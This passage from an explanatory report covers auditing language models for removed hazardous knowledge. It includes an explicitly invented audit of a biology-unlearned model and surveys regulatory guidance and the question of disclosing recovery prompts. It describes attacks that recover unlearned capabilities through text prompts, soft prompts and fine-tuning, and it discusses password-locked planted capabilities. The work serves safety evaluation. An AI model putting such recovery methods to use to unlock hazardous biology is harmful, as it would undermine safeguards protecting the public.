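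Auditors should choose the passing score before they start. Otherwise, an auditor who finds 38% recovery can set the limit at 40% afterwards. Xu and colleagues recommend declaring in advance the thresholds, search budgets and dates of any later tests. They also recommend starting each attack from a fresh copy of the unlearned model, so that one attack can't affect the next. If an attack changes the weights, auditors should make the same change to the reference model.

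The questions should also be divided in advance. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the EU, Japan and the United States, suggests three separate sets in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Evaluators explore with two to five questions, tune their methods on 70% to 80% of the rest, and keep the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score. The Network calls tuning on the final questions one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work. In a recovery search, the reserved questions also guard against mistaking answers stored in the prompt for knowledge left in the model.

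### An invented report

The model, the auditors and all the numbers in this example are invented. A developer has unlearned hazardous biology from a seven-billion-parameter language model. The developer wants to offer the model through a text interface, then let customers fine-tune their own copies on up to one million tokens, and perhaps publish the weights later.

| Item | Entry in the invented report |
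|---|---|
| Capability and test | Troubleshooting hazardous work with viruses; 1,000 questions with four options each, 300 of them reserved for final scores; a score of 50% counts as recovery |
| Access | Weights, gradients and the original model |
| Searches | 60 text-prompt runs with two algorithms, 500 steps each; 20 soft-prompt runs, 3,000 steps each; fine-tuning with four learning rates and three kinds of data; 900 GPU-hours in total |
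| Controls | The same searches on a model of the same design, pretrained without hazardous biology; both models learned a harmless subject equally fast |
| Planted capabilities | Text prompts found 17 of 20; fine-tuning found 12 within the one-million-token cap and 19 without it |
| Relearning cost | 6 million tokens to reach 50%, against 15 million for the control, a relative cost of 0.4 |
| Probability bound | No harmful answers to 30,000 prompts drawn at random from biology conversations in the developer's logs; at most 1 in 10,000, with 95% confidence |
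| Not searched | Long conversations; copies with the weights stored at lower precision |

The planted capabilities involved harmless subjects. The auditors knew that either a text password or training on a suitable dataset of under a million tokens could unlock each one, so any miss was a failure of the search.

The remaining item is the best recovery by each method, on the 300 reserved questions.

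| Search | Original model | Unlearned model | Never-trained control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain questions | 68% | 31% | 30% |
| Text prompts | 71% | 36% | 35% |
| Soft prompts | 72% | 39% | 37% |
| Fine-tuning, up to 1 million tokens | 73% | 38% | 36% |
| Fine-tuning, up to 20 million tokens | 74% | 64% | 54% |

Soft prompts raised the model's score from 31% to 39%, but the control's score rose almost as much, so most of the gain probably came from getting better at taking the quiz. Without the control, an auditor might take the gain as a sign of leftover knowledge.

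### Three conclusions from the same evidence

| Planned release | What the auditors could write |
|---|---|
| Text interface | Our searches recovered no more than the control could show, and they find most weaknesses of the kinds we planted. We support release with monitoring. |
| Fine-tuning, capped at 1 million tokens | We found no recovery under the cap, but our search often misses it. We support a trial with vetted customers. |
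| Open weights | The model kept knowledge that further training brings back. We do not support release on the grounds that the capability is gone. |

The evidence is strongest for the text interface. The best text prompt brought the unlearned model to within one percentage point of the control, but sampling error on 300 questions is about five points either way, so a few points of leftover knowledge are still possible. If the chance of recovery was 50% before the search, the failed search would lower it to 13%, given a detection rate of 17 in 20. But that rate comes from only 20 trials and could be as low as 66%, which would leave a 25% chance.

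The probability bound concerns people who aren't attacking the model. If customers send two million biology prompts a month, a rate of 1 in 10,000 still allows 200 harmful answers a month. The bound assumes that the auditors recognised every harmful answer. If they missed one in ten, it rises to about 1.1 in 10,000. The auditors can accept this much uncertainty largely because the developer can watch for harmful answers and withdraw the model.

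For capped fine-tuning, the scores look just as good, at 38% against 36%. The unlearned model also learned a harmless subject normally, so nothing was blocking the training. But under the cap, the search found only 12 of the 20 planted capabilities, so a failed search would lower a 50% chance of recovery only to 29%. The conclusion also depends on the cap, because six million tokens brought the model to 50%. A customer who could run six training jobs in a row on the same copy might reach that score, so the auditors would have to test how the developer enforces the limit.

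Anyone who downloads the weights can train the model for as long as they like. The relative cost of 0.4 means the unlearned model had kept something useful, which contradicts the claim that the capability is gone.

But the control also reached 50%, after only 15 million tokens, so even complete removal wouldn't have made this model safe to publish if attackers could get suitable training data. Searching the model can't show how hard that data is to get.

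Nobody can recall weights after their release, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also points out, and there are no commonly adopted standards for deciding when to release an advanced model openly. Meanwhile, attack methods keep improving. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* says that a developer probably can't find test attackers who stand in for "the entirety of the ML research community", and suggests forecasting and monitoring improvements in attack methods. A developer can act on what the monitoring finds if it hosts the model, but mostly can't once the weights are public.

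### One number or a profile

The choice of what goes into a single score can decide the result, although an official comparing two models would find one score easier to use than nine items. Xu and colleagues give an example from OpenUnlearning, which compares unlearning methods under matched conditions on TOFU. OpenUnlearning's overall score combines memorisation, privacy and general usefulness. Gradient difference strongly suppressed the forgotten material but did badly on privacy, because its model differed from the retrained reference. Leaving privacy out of the score reversed the ranking in favour of gradient difference.

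Xu and colleagues propose an evidence profile with six parts instead:

- efficacy: how much influence the target still has
- specificity: whether unrelated knowledge changed
- utility: whether the model still does its other work well
- robustness: whether the removal withstands attempts at recovery
- persistence: whether it survives later updates
- completeness: whether the tests covered every part of the system that the request concerned.

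A model passes only if it meets every limit, under every declared type of access and at every declared time, so a good score on one part can't make up for a failure on another. A missing test leaves the claim unsupported. When the profile was applied to nine studies, six had no suitable test of persistence and seven had no suitable test of completeness.

They do allow a summary number for coverage. For each route p by which the target could reappear, let w be its weight, let z be 1 if the auditor completed the tests and 0 otherwise, and let b be 1 if the model passed them:

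coverage tested = Σ w × z / Σ w

coverage passed = Σ w × z × b / Σ w

Suppose the invented report lists ten equally weighted routes. The auditors tested eight, and the model passed seven, failing only the uncapped fine-tuning. Coverage is 80% for routes tested and 70% for routes passed. If the auditors count translations as five routes, one for each language, these figures rise to 86% and 79% without any new evidence. Xu and colleagues warn about this and ask for a common list of routes and weights whenever anyone compares two systems.

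Neither figure would help the official much, because the one failed route is the only route that matters if the weights are open, and it is irrelevant if users have only a text interface.

Mazhar and Galhotra would also replace the single verdict, but mainly to help developers repair the model. Their "leakage report" would rank the routes by how much influence remains on each. It would give a level of assurance instead of a pass or fail, because the auditor's map of the routes may be wrong.

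As a reasonable compromise, the report can give one headline number for each planned release, the best recovery by any search that the release would permit, next to the control's score under the same search. In the invented case, that gives 36% against 35% for the text interface, 38% against 36% for capped fine-tuning, and 64% against 54% for open weights. Soft prompts don't count towards the first two because customers can't feed in vectors. The report still has to include the full profile, since these numbers don't show how hard the auditors looked.

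### What official guidance covers

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) has some of the most detailed requirements. It covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most advanced ones, so a small model like Zephyr would probably fall outside it. Following the code is optional. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

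Developers who sign the code commit to thorough elicitation, which means trying to bring out everything a model can do. Their testers must at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in the scenario they are assessing. They must also test safety measures against fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaks, to a depth that depends on how much the release decision relies on those measures. Testers should get activations and gradients where appropriate, along with the version of the model that has the fewest safety measures. For an unlearned model, that version could well be the original model from before unlearning, which several of the best searches need.

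The developer then reports to the EU's AI Office how its testers elicited the model, how they scored it, and what resources they had. The report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The developer must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which its case for release would no longer hold, and update the report if one occurs. A claim that a capability has been removed needs to state such conditions too. For the invented model, one would be a new attack that reaches 50% with less than a million tokens.

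The code leaves most of the other items open. Its appendix on model evaluations doesn't require a control model that never learned the capability, or measurements of how often the search finds planted capabilities and how much training it takes to restore the unlearned one. Developers may estimate a risk in words such as "moderate" instead of giving a probability. They must add a safety margin, in case testers failed to bring out a model's full ability, but the margin only has to "be appropriate for the systemic risk".

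METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, comes closer to asking for a detection rate. Its example guidelines (2024) suggest checking the whole procedure on a reference model and perhaps on a password-locked one. Evaluators also sign a declaration that they know of no "easy ways the model performance could be dramatically improved". Ideally, another team then tries to improve on their result. This would test an unlearning audit directly, because if a second team with the same budget recovers the capability, the first team's report was too optimistic. METR describes these recommendations as informed guesses and had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way at the time.

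In a separate report, METR (2024) explains that the margin should allow for outsiders as well as the developer, because people who steal a model's weights can keep improving it after the evaluation ends. METR tried to estimate such gains with agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, but those gains came from making a working model better at tasks, so they may be a poor guide to how much of an unlearned capability a longer search would recover.

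Other guidance focuses on how to run and record tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls for a suitable baseline and a pilot study, and its researchers share "both positive and negative results". The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants evaluators to record which settings they tried, which they discarded, and why. For a recovery search, that record would show whether a reported success was the best of five attempts or of five thousand. But the Network's guidance leaves out adversarial testing and the interpretation of results, the two hardest parts of an unlearning audit.

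*Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), from NIST, the US federal standards agency, presents a second draft of voluntary guidance on misuse. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a draft on benchmark tests, and the Network builds on that draft. Benchmark practice covers the first row of scores in the invented report, but the rows below it depend on adversarial search.

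### Removal claims by developers

In a system card, the report that accompanies a new model, a developer may claim to have trained the model to refuse hazardous requests, filtered hazardous material out of the training data, or removed the knowledge afterwards by unlearning. A refusal rate supports only the first claim. For filtering, the useful comparison is with a similar model trained on unfiltered data. For unlearning, it is with the original model and a control model that was never trained on the hazardous material.

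The evidence that developers publish about elicitation helps to show how much a model can do. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the practices of eight developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with the EU code's requirement. These include flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and scores that count the best of five attempts in tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. To show that a model can no longer do something, a developer would also have to report what its search would have missed.

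Two published claims about hazardous biology show why an audit report should give the details of its search. Li and colleagues reported how many questions, steps and hours their failed prompt search used, so readers could see how narrow it was even before Łucki and colleagues found a prefix that worked.

*Deep Ignorance* likewise gives the settings behind its claim about fine-tuning. When Rosati and colleagues later got a filtered model past their target much sooner, readers could check how the two tests differed.

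### Whether to publish the inputs that worked

An auditor who finds a prompt that recovers hazardous knowledge has to decide who should see the prompt. If the auditor publishes it, other researchers can check whether it works and whether it recovers the capability instead of supplying it. Without it, they have to trust the auditor. Feng and colleagues could examine Łucki and colleagues' prefix closely because they had its length and could run it themselves.

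A text prompt that works on a hosted model will work for anyone who copies it, at least until the developer repairs the model. If the weights are public, the developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. When the unlearning was meant to fulfill a deletion request, publishing an input that makes the model produce the deleted information, such as someone's phone number, effectively publishes that information again.

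The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* sets different levels of detail for different readers. The AI Office receives the sample inputs and outputs. The public gets a summary, from which the developer removes anything that would weaken its safety measures. Outside evaluators who follow the developer's disclosure policy may publish their findings, and the developer normally can't delay them by more than 30 business days, except in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. The code doesn't specify who decides whether publishing a particular prompt would do so, which gives a developer some room to delay an embarrassing result.

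The harm from publishing a successful prompt depends on what else an attacker could do. The prefix for the RMU model gave attackers little, because the weights were already public and brief training on ten harmless texts recovered more of the capability. A soft prompt for a hosted model is also fairly safe to publish, since users of a text interface can't enter vectors. Publishing a short text prompt is dangerous when it works on a widely used service and perhaps on similar models too.

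If a prompt unlocks a dangerous capability, the auditor should publish the method, the number of attempts, the scores and the controls, but give the prompt only to the developer, the regulator and a second auditor who can repeat the test. The auditor can also publish a cryptographic hash of the prompt combined with a long random number. The hash reveals nothing useful, but if the auditor later releases the prompt and the number, anyone can confirm that the prompt is the one from the original audit. Inputs that unlocked planted capabilities are safe to publish in full because the hidden subjects were harmless. Other researchers can use these inputs to check the detection rate.

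The case for releasing the prompt is stronger after a repair. The developer should first run a new search on the repaired model, because a repair that blocks one prompt may leave close variants working, and the published prompt would help attackers find them.
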